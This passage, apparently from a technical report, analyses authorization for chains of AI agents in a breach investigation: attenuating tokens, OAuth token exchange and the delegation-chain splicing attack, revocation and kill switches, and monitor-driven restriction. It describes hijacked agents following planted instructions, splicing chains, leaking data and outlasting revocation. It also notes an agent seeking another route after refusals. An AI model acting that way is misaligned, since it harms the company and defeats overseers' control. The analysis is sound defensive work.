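Even so, the March rules let an agent pass on some permissions wider than its own. An asterisk could stand for any characters except a path separator such as "/", so "/data/\*" covered "/data/q3.pdf" but not "/data/reports/q3.pdf". But the draft gave "/data/reports/\*" as an example of a valid narrowing of "/data/\*". An agent limited to "/data/\*" could therefore have granted access to "/data/reports/q3.pdf", which it couldn't read itself. This seems to be an oversight.

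The June version drops these patterns from its core, along with regular expressions and two other types that are hard to compare. It still refuses some grants that are obviously narrower. Suppose the coordinator may search every host except the finance director's, and grants the forensics agent access only to host 10.0.5.42. The gateway would reject this grant because the rules don't let an exact value follow a list of exclusions. The security team could avoid the problem by listing the other 1,999 hosts in the coordinator's token.

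Developers can register new types of constraint, such as one for folders. Each type needs a comparison procedure that always finishes, never accepts a wider grant, and gives the same answer in every implementation. Asor instead allows a wildcard only as the final part of a dotted name, so "siem.\*" covers "siem.dns-logs", but "siem.\*.read" is not allowed. Software can then compare two names by checking how they begin.

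The gateway could also test each request against every token in the chain, as it would with a macaroon. This would have contained the mistake with "/data/\*", because the earlier token excluded the file. The comparison would still be useful for finding errors like the one in the published chain, but security would no longer depend on it alone.

That seems prudent while the comparison rules are new. Niyikiza describes the capability rule as novel and says its formal verification is in progress. An automated search found no counterexamples, but it covered only cases with up to eight constraints and eight values.

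### Old tokens and stolen keys

After Niyikiza announced the June version on a mailing list, Neil Madden (2026), who calls himself a big fan of macaroons, asked why agents shouldn't use them. When a holder adds a condition to a macaroon, the holder replaces the old tag with a new one before passing the macaroon on. With AATs, the log reader receives the coordinator's token as part of the chain, and that token remains valid. Madden asked what would prevent the log reader from using it.

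Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that the coordinator's token stays valid on purpose, because the coordinator may need to create several narrower tokens for different agents while continuing its own work. The log reader can't use the coordinator's token without the coordinator's private key. But anyone who steals that key can use the token's full authority until the token expires or somebody revokes it. Niyikiza acknowledged that AATs don't replace keys as macaroons do and promised to add the comparison to the draft.

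The practical difference is smaller than it might seem, because a coordinator with a macaroon also keeps a secret, its original tag t₀, and a thief who obtained it could search the whole log store. The remaining differences are how easily the secret can leak and how much access it gives.

A macaroon's tag has to accompany every request, so it may pass through a model's context or another agent's messages, whereas a private key can stay in the software around the model. But a private key works with every unexpired token issued to it, while a tag works only with its own macaroon and those made from it. If the forensics agent used the same key for all its investigations, one theft would expose them all. Using a new key for each task would prevent this.

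In the repaired chain, a thief with an agent's key and token could read as much as someone who had hijacked that agent, until the token expired. If the key belonged to the forensics agent or the coordinator, the thief could also sign new tokens for accomplices. A thief with a key could probably find the matching token easily, because agents send tokens with their requests.

If the software around an agent's model signs every request the model outputs, an attacker who hijacks the model can make any search the token allows without stealing the agent's key.

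The chain also reveals information, because AATs are signed but not encrypted. Anyone who sees the log reader's tokens learns which host and dates the company is investigating, and that the coordinator can search everything. An intruder could use this to decide when to leave or which machine to move to. Encrypted connections would hide the tokens from outsiders, but not from someone who had taken over the log reader's software.

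### Threats the draft doesn't cover

Niyikiza lists several threats that AATs don't address. Someone who steals the security team's signing key can issue a root token for anything, and every later check will pass. A compromised gateway can ignore the tokens. The list also includes stolen agent keys, as the exchange with Madden suggests, and attacks that extract a model's weights or hidden instructions and use them to predict or manipulate its behaviour.

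The most relevant gap for the breach investigation is that an agent can misuse its permissions without exceeding them. An AAT doesn't control which permitted searches the log reader makes, in what order or how often. Niyikiza suggests rate limits, audit logs and monitoring to address this. An agent in the middle of the chain can also narrow a grant in an attacker's favour. For example, a hijacked forensics agent could restrict the log reader to the wrong day's logs without breaking any of the six rules.

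The log store still interprets the arguments, so a token can't correct for an address that has moved from one machine to another.

### Two related proposals

Prakash published the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) in March 2026. It uses an ordinary signed token for a single delegation and a Biscuit token for longer chains. Each delegation block identifies both agents, narrows the permissions and records the purpose.

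AIP blocks are also fairly small, at 340–380 bytes each. A single AAT is typically 1–4 KB, so a chain may not fit in a web request's header, and Niyikiza recommends sending it in the body instead. In Prakash's test with several agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It rejected all 600 attempted attacks, though Prakash both designed the protocol and ran these tests.

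AIP can add a final block that records the cost of the work and a hash of the result. In the breach investigation, the hash could show whether the forensics agent had altered the log reader's report before passing it on. But a hijacked log reader could sign the hash of a false report, so the hash wouldn't show whether the report was accurate.

Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026) proposes "delegation capability tokens" for the same purpose. Prakash says they build on macaroons and that the paper came with no protocol or working software. The proposal supports the general idea of tokens that agents can narrow, but the company can't install it.

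## Asking a central server for a narrower token at each step

The company could instead have a central server issue every token. OAuth already has an extension for this. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. Unlike the AAT, token exchange has the approval of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. However, it doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one.

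### An exchange for the log reader

An authorization server issues tokens after checking requests against the company's rules. To bring in the log reader, the forensics agent sends the server:

- a subject token, which represents the party the work is for. The forensics agent uses its own access token, which names the security team as its subject.
- an actor token, which represents the agent that will do the work. Here it is a credential that identifies the log reader.
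- the permissions it wants for the log reader, which OAuth calls the scope.
- the service where the log reader will use the new token, in this case the gateway.

The server checks both tokens. If the company's rules allow the request, it returns a token for the log reader, with fields like these:

```
{
  "sub": "security-team",
  "aud": "log-gateway",
  "exp": 1775851200,
  "scope": "telemetry.query",
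  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "log_search",
    "source": "siem:dns-logs",
    "host": "10.0.5.42",
    "start": "2026-04-09T14:00:00Z",
    "end": "2026-04-10T14:00:00Z"
  }],
  "act": {
    "sub": "log-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "forensics-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
    }
  }
}
```

OAuth calls these fields claims. The "act" claim (short for "actor") names the log reader, which is acting now, with the earlier agents nested inside it. The scope is a list of words whose meanings each service defines, so it is an awkward way to express a host and two times. This example therefore puts the host and times in "authorization_details", an OAuth field for structured permissions.

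The actor token is optional. Without one, the log reader's new token would make it look like the security team, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. Even with an actor token, the server can decide whether the new token names both parties.

### What the standard requires about scope

Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but they leave the rules to each company. A request doesn't have to include a scope, the server doesn't have to compare the new token's permissions with the old token's, and the new token can outlast the old one.

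In the published chain, the forensics agent has permission only for network flows but requests a token for DNS logs. A server would refuse if it compared the request with the forensics agent's permissions, but would issue the token if it checked only whether agents like the log reader may read DNS logs. The standard allows either check, even though issuing the token breaks monotonic narrowing, so the company has to add the subset rule itself.

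The standard does require the server to list in its response the scope it granted, if that differs from the scope requested. So if the server dropped DNS logs from a request, the forensics agent's software could detect the change.

A request can also cover more than the agent needs. Suppose the forensics agent needs to read logs and write tickets, and asks for "read" and "write" at the log store and the ticket system. Under the standard, this is a request for both permissions at both services, including permission to write to the log store. The agent should ask for a separate token for each service.

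The company should also make the server check who is requesting a token. The standard makes this check optional, but Jones and colleagues warn that without it, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

### A correct list of agents doesn't show that permissions narrowed

The "act" claim shows who took part in a chain, but not how much authority each agent passed on. If the server issued tokens for both the published chain and the repaired chain, the log reader's "act" claim would correctly list the same three agents in each: the log reader, the forensics agent and the coordinator. But the forensics agent had access to DNS logs to pass on only in the repaired chain.

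The gateway can't determine this from the rest of the token either, because the token contains only the log reader's permissions. With AATs, the gateway also receives the earlier tokens and can compare them.

The standard also requires the gateway to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the agent acting now. The earlier agents in the list are "informational only". If the security team learned that an attacker had hijacked the forensics agent, a gateway that followed this rule couldn't refuse the log reader's search merely because the forensics agent was in the list.

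### Joining two unrelated investigations

The list of agents can also be false. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how a hijacked agent could join parts of two genuine chains into one that never occurred. Chiradeep Chhaya (2026) reported this attack in February to the IETF's OAuth working group, which maintains the standard.

Suppose the company is also running a payroll audit, unrelated to the breach investigation. The finance team has authorised an audit coordinator, which has delegated to a payroll agent. An attacker hijacks the forensics agent and obtains a credential that identifies the payroll agent. The forensics agent then requests a token exchange, with its own token as the subject token and the payroll agent's credential as the actor token.

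The server checks both tokens and finds them genuine. The standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. The server issues a properly signed token whose chain runs from the security team through the coordinator and the forensics agent to the payroll agent.

Chhaya found this by analysing the text of the standard, with help from the AI models Claude and Gemini. The write-up doesn't report a test on a running server.

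In this example, splicing falsifies the audit record. The payroll agent did nothing, but the token lists it as the agent acting for the security team. If the token is a bearer token, the forensics agent can search with it, and the gateway will record the payroll agent as the reader, so anyone who later investigates the search will start with the wrong agent.

Splicing doesn't necessarily give the attacker more data. If the server never grants more than the subject token allows, the new token covers at most the 144 host-source-hours the forensics agent could already read. But if the attacker has also hijacked the payroll agent, that agent can now read logs it couldn't before.

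The harm could be greater at a company that stores data for many customers. In one of the write-up's examples, a storage service uses the token's subject to decide whose data to open, so a spliced token lets one customer's agent read another customer's data.

The resulting chain is sometimes accurate, though. If the forensics agent does hand its work to the payroll agent, the token correctly records the handoff. The problem is that nobody gave the forensics agent permission to involve the payroll agent.

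Checking that permissions narrow at each step would catch a splice only if it widened them, which this one doesn't. The standard's optional "may_act" claim, which names who may act next, is a better defence. If the forensics agent's token named only the log reader, the server could refuse the payroll agent. But the attacker could still use a credential that the log reader had obtained for a different job, because "may_act" identifies the agent but not the task.

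### Objections from the working group

In March, Jeff Lombardo, a security specialist at Amazon Web Services, objected to part of the report. Chhaya had cited a critical flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, a service that manages companies' logins, as a real-world precedent. Lombardo said the flaw came from unsigned tokens and a missing check on which customer a token belonged to, neither of which involves splicing. Chhaya conceded the connection was weaker than the report had suggested.

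Lombardo also argued that each server has to decide for itself which exchanges are too risky. Agents often choose their helpers while they work, so a server can't have a list of a chain's agents in advance. He agreed that the standard should give more security guidance, but opposed new mandatory rules and thought any standard for chains of agents belonged in a separate document.

Chhaya accepted the separate document but replied that developers can't weigh a risk nobody has told them about. As far as Chhaya knows, no mainstream authorization server checks whether a delegation chain is genuine. Chhaya now mainly wants the specification to name the attacks. That seems reasonable, because a warning is easy to add and leaves each company free to choose its own rules.

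Splicing can still do harm even though the standard forbids access decisions based on earlier agents. That rule protects access only where developers follow it, and it doesn't protect the audit record. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* argues that companies will use the list of agents anyway, for example to check whether a person was involved or how many agents a request passed through.

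Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on a related OAuth draft for AI agents, suggested a stricter check. Each token can name its intended recipient, and the server would refuse an exchange unless that recipient matched the actor token. The server would then reject a token meant for the forensics agent if it came with the payroll agent's credential. The forensics agent would have to request a token addressed to the log reader before involving it.

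But a hijacked forensics agent could ask for a token addressed to the payroll agent instead. Chhaya points out that the server therefore still needs a rule about which agents may delegate to which. Matching names can also be difficult, because a company might run fifty copies of its log reader, each with its own identifier, while the token names only the service as a whole.

### Signed delegation records

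*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a record of each delegation to the token. Each record lists the delegating agent, the recipient and the time, and the server signs it. The paper recommends but does not require that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server can't invent a delegation without that agent's key. A gateway that accepts records without the agent's signature doesn't get this protection.

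The draft also adds the missing subset rule, which requires the server to refuse a request for more scope than the delegating agent has. The server would therefore refuse the published chain's request for DNS logs. But comparing two policies may be impractical if a company uses a complex policy language for the limits. The gateway may then rely on the server's signature instead of comparing the policies itself.

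The gateway may also be unable to check ordinary scopes. The draft requires the gateway to confirm that the scope never grew, but makes the scope field in each record optional. If the records omit the scope, the gateway has only the log reader's final scope and nothing to compare it with. A company that wants an independent check should require the scope in every record.

There is another problem with the rule for checking that the records form a continuous chain. The newest record comes first, so the log reader's token would contain:

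| Position | Delegating agent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | forensics agent | log reader |
| 1 | coordinator | forensics agent |

The delegating agent at position 0 should match the recipient at position 1, and here both are the forensics agent. As printed, the rule requires the delegating agent at position 1 to match the recipient at position 0. It would compare the coordinator with the log reader and reject the chain. The draft's own two-step example would fail the same way. This is probably a mistake, but a developer who implemented the rule literally would block every correct chain with more than one delegation.

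Signed records would only partly prevent splicing. A hijacked forensics agent could sign a delegation to the payroll agent, and the record would correctly show that the forensics agent signed it. The gateway must also check that whoever presents the token is its named recipient, so the forensics agent couldn't search as the payroll agent without that agent's credential. Company policy still determines whether the server should have allowed the delegation. Liu and colleagues recommend asking a person to approve the first delegation to any new agent, so someone on the security team could ask why a payroll agent needs DNS logs.

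### Verifiable actor chains

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on proving who took part. The draft explicitly excludes business authorization policy, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should have received a permission.

The server gives each task an identifier that stays the same through every exchange. An agent joins the chain only when it requests a token to act further, not merely by receiving one. In the breach investigation, the log reader would therefore request its own token for the gateway.

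Companies can choose between two kinds of evidence. In the "declared" version, they rely on the server to keep the list correctly. In the "verified" version, each agent also signs its own step, and the token carries a cryptographic summary that links the steps. A hijacked forensics agent then shouldn't be able to add the payroll agent to the list without the payroll agent's key.

Each version comes in three forms, which show the recipient the whole chain, part of it, or only the current agent. If an outside company ran the log store, the security team could hide the coordinator and the forensics agent from that company. But a gateway that sees only the log reader can't reject a search based on which agents came earlier in the chain.

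Both proposals are individual drafts, like the AAT, and not standards. Liu and colleagues published theirs on 6 June 2026, and it expires on 8 December. The second version of the draft by Prasad and colleagues is dated 15 June and expires on 17 December. A competing draft from July, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (McGuinness, 2026), proposes that each agent sign a statement of its own participation and of the target it authorised.

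### A central server or tokens that agents narrow

The table compares AATs with token exchange, assuming that the company has added the subset rule to its server.

| | Token exchange | AATs |
|---|---|---|
| Software that must compare the grants | server, before issuing the token | gateway, when a search arrives |
| When the published chain fails | before the log reader receives a token | at the log reader's first search |
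| Server requests per delegation | at least one | none |
| New delegations while the server is down | impossible | possible |
| Limit on the number of parallel log readers | server can count them | needs a separate counter |
| Earlier agents' permissions | can stay hidden | visible in the chain |

The server's main advantage is that it can apply rules that depend on more than one chain. If the forensics agent requested tokens for 2,000 log readers, the server could issue only ten or ask a person. It could also refuse to give one agent both log access and permission to send data outside the company. An agent can narrow its own AAT without asking anyone, so nothing outside the agent can apply such rules until the token is used.

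The extra request adds little delay compared with the time a language model takes. In Prakash's test of AIP, tasks took about 2.7 seconds on average, judging by the reported overhead. If a token exchange took 50 milliseconds, it would add about 2% to that time.

Depending on the server is a bigger drawback. Liu and colleagues recommend tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes, so a log reader that worked for its full six hours would need 24 to 72 of them. For 2,000 log readers, that would average two to seven exchanges a second, which a server could probably handle. But if the server were down for 20 minutes, every token would expire and all the searches would stop. As Chhaya notes, a server that approves every delegation has to be more reliable than one that only handles users' logins.

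This matters especially in a breach, because the intruder may have reached the authorization server too. The intruder could shut it down and halt the investigation, or take it over and issue tokens for any logs in the store. Someone who stole the security team's signing key could also issue AATs for any of those logs. But the team needs that key only for root tokens and can keep it offline the rest of the time, whereas the server needs its key at every exchange. A company that relies on token exchange should probably run a separate server for its investigations.

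A company could also combine the two methods. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (2026), another draft, proposes letting a program that holds an OAuth token issue a narrower one itself. In the breach investigation, the server could issue the forensics agent's token, because a mistake at that step could expose all 21,600,000 host-source-hours. The forensics agent could then narrow its own token for the log reader. A mistake at this second step could expose at most 144 host-source-hours, as long as the gateway checked the result.

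## When the evidence leads to a second host, or a grant must be withdrawn

Suppose that at 15:00 on 10 April the log reader reports an odd lookup from the night before: host 10.0.5.42 looked up the name of a file server and got the address 10.0.5.77. The forensics agent's network flows show a large transfer from that address a few minutes later. The intruder may have reached the file server too, but the forensics agent can see only the file server's traffic with the first host. Finding out whether 10.0.5.77 also contacted the intruder's server requires reading logs that the forensics agent's grant excludes.

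The objection to narrow grants is that investigators can't know in advance which machines they will need to examine. The problem also arises outside breach investigations. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, and found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. The AEGIS draft doesn't solve this either, because it assumes that delegation happens before the receiving agent starts work and leaves delegation in the middle of a task to the next version.

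### A new grant from the coordinator

The forensics agent can't issue a grant for 10.0.5.77, to itself or to the log reader, because its own grant covers only 10.0.5.42. If it signed one anyway, the gateway would reject it.

The coordinator can, because its root grant covers every host. This doesn't break monotonic narrowing, which compares a grant with the one it came from and not with whatever the recipient held before. If C is the set of requests the coordinator may make, and D₁ and D₂ are the sets allowed by the old and new grants, then

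D₁ ⊆ C and D₂ ⊆ C, so D₁ ∪ D₂ ⊆ C.

The forensics agent's access has grown over time, but it still lies within the coordinator's. *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves, similarly lets grants change after an agent has started and checks each new grant against the issuer's own access. The issuer may be the agent's grandparent, so the coordinator could also give the log reader access to the DNS logs for 10.0.5.77 directly.

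If the two hosts need different periods, the coordinator should keep the new grant separate from the old one, because a merged grant could allow the longer period for both.

The delay is short if the coordinator is running and only has to check the request. But the request is based on the log reader's report, which planted text could have produced. The coordinator can rule out an invented transfer by looking up the network flow itself, but it can't rule out a decoy this way, since an intruder who controls 10.0.5.42 can send real traffic to another machine to waste the investigators' time.

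### The whole subnet from the start

The coordinator could avoid the delay by granting the forensics agent the subnet 10.0.5.0/24 from the start. The "/24" fixes the first three numbers of the address, so the grant covers the 256 addresses from 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255. The forensics agent could then start investigating 10.0.5.77 at once and issue the log reader a grant for that host without asking anyone.

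If every address had a machine, the forensics agent could reach 36,864 host-source-hours instead of the 288 it needs for two hosts. The log reader's access doesn't have to grow as much, because the forensics agent can still give it one host at a time. The extra exposure therefore matters mainly if an attacker hijacks the forensics agent or persuades it to issue more grants.

Choosing a subnet also means guessing where the intruder will go. Network engineers usually group machines by location or function, but an intruder may move to a server on another floor, at 10.0.9.12. The coordinator would then have to issue a new grant anyway, after exposing about 250 machines that had nothing to do with the breach. The natural reaction is to choose a bigger subnet next time. Silverlock warns in *The Agent Access Model* (Cloudflare, August 2026) that policy owners may grant too much simply to avoid support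 tickets.

### A person approves each extension

The coordinator could instead ask someone on the security team before it extends the investigation. They might know that 10.0.5.77 is a backup server that copies files from every machine at night, which would explain the transfer. But a reply might take an hour, and the intruder can keep working in the meantime.

People also stop reading requests when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do (some cases had both problems). The reports cover only incidents, so they don't show how often approval prevents harm.

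A long record of approvals doesn't show that the requests were safe either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. If so, software that learned from those decisions would learn to allow requests that people had approved because they were tired or rushed. Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another route. A forensics agent that can't read the file server's logs might likewise ask an agent that can.

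Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, which can produce hundreds of prompts in a session. An investigation should need far fewer, but the number can rise quickly. If each machine led to two others, four rounds would produce 30 requests.

The approval has to cover one particular extension, so the person should sign a request that names the exact host, log sources and period. Otherwise, an agent could reuse an approval for the file server to access the finance director's machine. Niyikiza leaves approvals to add-on rules for the token format but lists what those rules should settle, including which request data the person signs, how recent the approval must be and whose approval counts.

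The table compares the three responses, assuming that the second host needs the same log sources and periods as the first.

| | New grant from the coordinator | Whole subnet | Person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before searching 10.0.5.77 | until the coordinator has checked the request | none | until somebody answers |
| Forensics agent's reach, in host-source-hours | 288 | up to 36,864 | 288 |
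| Log reader's reach, in host-source-hours | 48 | 48 to 6,144 | 48 |
| How the company ends up granting too much | the coordinator accepts every plausible lead | somebody picks a bigger subnet next time | the person approves by habit |

The best default seems to be for the coordinator to issue new grants, with a person approving only some of them. The security team could let the coordinator add, say, five hosts by itself and require approval for the sixth, or for any machine on a list of sensitive ones. Software outside the coordinator has to keep the count, because a hijacked coordinator would ignore the limit.

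### Withdrawing the grants at 16:00

Suppose the security team discovers at 16:00 on 10 April that an attacker has hijacked the forensics agent. If the team relies on expiry alone, the log reader keeps its access for another 4 hours and the forensics agent for another 22.

This may matter less for the logs themselves. The forensics agent's original grant covers a fixed 144 host-source-hours, which a program can copy in minutes, so the attacker probably had them before anyone noticed. Withdrawing the grant can't undo that, but it can stop the forensics agent from issuing grants to accomplices, sending the log reader to the wrong day, or reporting falsehoods to a coordinator that still trusts it.

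The delay matters more when every extra request does new harm. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that makes 100 requests a second after losing its authority. If the agent's credential expired after 60 seconds, 6,000 unauthorised requests went through. Periodic checks reduced this to 2,400. Sending out the revocation immediately still let 500 through, because the message took five seconds to arrive. A credential that stopped working after 50 uses let 50 through, however fast the agent worked.

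These results mostly restate the formulas behind the simulation, such as rate × lifetime for expiry. At the same rate, the forensics agent's 22 hours would allow 7.9 million requests. A limit on uses suits payments and deletions better than log searches, because one search can return a whole day's records.

### Withdrawing the log reader's grant as well

With cascading revocation, withdrawing the forensics agent's grant also ends the log reader's, which came from it. Otherwise, the log reader could keep working under authority that the forensics agent no longer had. AEGIS makes cascading revocation the default in rule DEL-024.

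DEL-025 allows an opt-out. The delegating agent must declare it when delegating, justify it in the stated purpose and include it in the audit record, and company policy may forbid it. The opt-out in AEGIS is meant for agents whose work should continue after the loss of their delegator. For example, a log reader might be halfway through saving records that the store will delete at midnight. Both delegations in the published chain keep the default.

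A companion chapter, AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), seems to contradict the opt-out. It requires software to withdraw everything delegated from revoked authority, all the way down the chain, and mentions no exception. The stricter rule is safer when authority is withdrawn because an agent was hijacked, since that agent may have written the opt-out itself.

In the same chapter's breach example, the head of Acme's security team finds at 15:42 on 10 April that the forensics agent is trying to send data out, and activates a kill switch. The kill switch revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions and cancels everything it has delegated, including the log reader's DNS access. The log reader keeps any permissions it got from elsewhere.

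After an extension, the forensics agent holds two grants. If the team withdrew only the first, the agent could still search 10.0.5.77 under the second. The kill switch stops both. But if the coordinator gave the log reader access to 10.0.5.77 directly, that grant remains valid, and the log reader can keep working on the second host while the team replaces the forensics agent. This serves the opt-out's purpose without an exception to the cascade.

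Software that cancels everything below a revoked agent would wrongly stop agents that another valid chain still authorises. *VERA* (2026) therefore aims to revoke a single delegation and leave such agents active. The team might still prefer to stop the log reader too, because it took its instructions from a hijacked agent for some time.

AEGIS allows at most 60 seconds for a kill switch to take effect everywhere. It sets no limit for ordinary revocations, but each developer must publish their own. It also requires that nobody can use a revoked grant for any action not yet complete at the moment of revocation, which is impossible if some enforcement points may not receive the revocation for up to a minute. In practice, a company can expect a kill switch to take up to a minute.

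AEGIS never reinstates a revoked grant. After the team has cleaned up, a fresh forensics agent gets a new identity and new grants, so the log reader needs a new grant too. A false alarm is therefore disruptive, and an intruder who can trigger the kill switch can halt the investigation. AEGIS suggests that a senior person confirm any use of the switch, which protects against this but takes time.

### Why offline checks delay a withdrawal

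The gateway checks Attenuating Authorization Tokens without contacting a server, and the tokens don't change when the security team withdraws a grant. At 16:00 their signatures are still genuine, and they won't expire for hours. *Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a credential's signature and expiry date can't show whether anybody has revoked it since it was issued. Niyikiza leaves revocation out of the specification and regards the trade-off as inherent in offline checking.

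Withdrawing a grant is easy in the breach investigation because every search passes through one gateway. The team can set the gateway to reject the forensics agent's token. The log reader has to present the whole chain, so its searches fail too, as do those of any other log readers the forensics agent created without telling anyone.

A company with hundreds of enforcement points has to notify all of them when it withdraws a grant. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026) describes the usual options, which are to distribute revocation notices that each enforcement point stores locally or to issue credentials that expire quickly. An enforcement point that has lost its connection can't receive the notice and will still accept the revoked tokens. If it refuses all requests until it has a recent revocation list, it can no longer work offline.

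Token exchange has a different weakness. The log reader's token doesn't contain the forensics agent's, so the gateway can't reject the log reader's token by blocking the forensics agent's. The server has to revoke each token separately, or stop issuing new ones and wait for the existing ones to expire. Okta, which sells login and access management, explains that a disabled agent's existing tokens work until they expire unless somebody revokes them.

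Short lifetimes help with both methods, but only if they apply high enough in the chain. Suppose the log reader's token lasts five minutes and the forensics agent renews it. If the forensics agent is hijacked, it will keep renewing that token until the forensics agent's own token expires at 14:00 on 11 April. The coordinator therefore also has to renew the forensics agent's token every few minutes. Niyikiza warns that a 24-hour token gives its holder 24 hours of authority, however narrow its scope. The forensics agent's token lasts that long if the coordinator delegates to it at 14:00 on 10 April.

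Another method, described in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), ties a child agent's credential to regular signals that its parent is still running. The child's authority lapses soon after the signals stop. This works well if the parent crashes or the team shuts it down, but a hijacked parent could presumably keep sending the signals.

### Work that has already started

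Withdrawing a grant may not stop work that an agent has handed to another system. Suppose at 15:50 the log reader scheduled an export of the DNS logs for 18:00. The export system accepted the job while the grant was valid, and may not check the grant again before running the job.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose that every system that can act on a withdrawn grant should block it and account for the jobs it has already accepted. Software then reports whether all the work has stopped, some is still running, or the status is unknown, and it never counts missing information as success.

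The researchers tested this with a small set of simulated cases. A scheduled job still ran in the two cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in one where it withdrew the authority without installing a barrier. With a barrier, the system refused the job, even after a restart. All 17 test cases came out as expected, but the researchers designed the cases themselves. The method also doesn't work with an outside service that offers no way to check or block its jobs.

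### Authority that only shrinks during a task

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model applies narrowing over the course of a task. When the task starts, software fixes a ceiling on what all the agents working on it may do. Their permissions can then shrink but never grow beyond that ceiling. If the task is to investigate 10.0.5.42, nobody can add 10.0.5.77 to it. The coordinator's new grant obeys monotonic narrowing along the chain but would break this rule, so the security team would have to authorise a second task.

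Permissions shrink through what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. The company decides beforehand which events trigger it and which permissions each event removes. In the breach investigation, the first search of the DNS logs could remove every agent's permission to send data outside the company:

1. The log reader searches the logs, and the software that carries out its requests holds back the result.
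2. Every enforcement point switches to the stricter rules, clears its stored decisions and confirms the change.
3. The log reader receives the records only after all the confirmations arrive. If one is missing, it gets nothing.

The order matters because it keeps text planted in the logs from reaching the model until the way out is closed. The same order would also block the forensics agent's leak through an internal service, but only if the company classed that service as a way out.

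Even a person cannot restore a permission during the task. Silverlock compares repeated approvals to the Windows prompts that users learned to click away, and reserves human judgement for defining tasks and for a few risky actions already within the ceiling. If requests fail repeatedly, someone can review them and broaden the limits for future tasks. Silverlock treats these failures as weak evidence for doing so, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

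The drawback for an investigation is that it must start a new task for each new host. The second task has to run in isolation from the first, and the findings it inherits may put it under the stricter rules immediately. A company could instead define the task as the whole breach and set a ceiling that covers every host, but that ceiling wouldn't limit much.

The evidence is one worked example. A finance agent reads a payment company's report and loses access to that company's support desk as a result. It then encounters a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the software blocks the action. Silverlock describes a reference architecture and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the ratchet would block legitimate work. Cloudflare sells the kind of network controls the model relies on.

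### Warnings that travel up the chain

Cascading revocation passes down the chain of agents, but trouble in an investigation is likely to start at the bottom, with the agent that reads the intruder's text. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes that a security alert about one agent should also restrict the agents above it.

They separate the most an agent may do under its delegation, D, from what it may do at the moment, E:

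E = D ∩ B ∩ P

(The letters B and P are simplified from the original.) B is what the current state of that branch of work allows, and P is what policy allows given the condition of the agent and the relevant agents above it. A branch can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode, and jail mode might allow access only to approved diagnostic material. Since E is an intersection, no alert can give an agent more than D.

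Suppose a monitor reports that the log reader has followed an instruction in the DNS logs. The branch for 10.0.5.42 goes into jail mode, and the forensics agent can no longer delegate or send data as part of that work, even though the monitor reported only the log reader. The forensics agent's unrelated payroll audit continues. The tokens stay valid, so the company can restore access after a false alarm. Neither AEGIS's revocation nor Cloudflare's ratchet allows access to be restored.

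The hard part is deciding what belongs to the branch. The search of 10.0.5.77 began with the log reader's report, so an alert about the log reader ought to affect that search too. But if the company recorded the search as a separate task, the alert would not affect it under Agent-ZTA. Policy also has to be strict enough about reading. In one of the paper's cases, an agent near the top of the chain is compromised to some degree, and the agent at the bottom loses permission to write but can still read. That would protect very little here, because the log reader only reads.

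Agent-ZTA depends on a separate monitor to detect hijacked agents in time. Agent-ZTA refuses a request if a required report is missing or out of date, so an intruder who could stop the monitor from reporting might also stop the investigation.

Khan and Syed support the design with short proofs and six worked decisions, which show that the rules give the intended answers if the alerts are correct. They haven't measured how fast restrictions take effect or how many attacks those restrictions contain, and they acknowledge that an ordinary policy system with the same information about the chain might work just as well.

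## What two experiments measured

DelegateGuard and SentinelAgent, both from 2026, are among the few proposals for delegation chains that come with experiments. Each stopped most of the attacks in its tests. But both combine monotonic narrowing with other controls, and narrowing seems to account for only a modest share of their success.

### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built an enforcement point for agents that handle confidential data. Each grant in their system records:

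- the agent that holds it
- the purpose
- the labels of the data the agent may handle, such as "confidential contract"
- the operations it may perform
- the destinations it may send data to
- how many more times the permission can be delegated
- whether somebody has revoked it.

Call the labels L, the operations O, the destinations S and the remaining delegations d. An agent may create a new grant only if

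L₂ ⊆ L₁, O₂ ⊆ O₁, S₂ ⊆ S₁ and d₂ < d₁,

and the new purpose is the same as the old one or part of it. Because d has to fall, every new grant is a strict subset of the last, even if the agent passes on all its data, operations and destinations. So an agent never has to withhold something the next one needs merely to satisfy the rule.

In the researchers' example, an agent summarises a contract and asks a formatting agent to lay out the summary. The contract contains a planted instruction for the formatting agent to send the restrictive clauses to an outside address. The formatting agent's grant lets it send data only to the user, so the enforcement point blocks the transfer. It would also block the formatting agent from creating a helper that could use the outside address.

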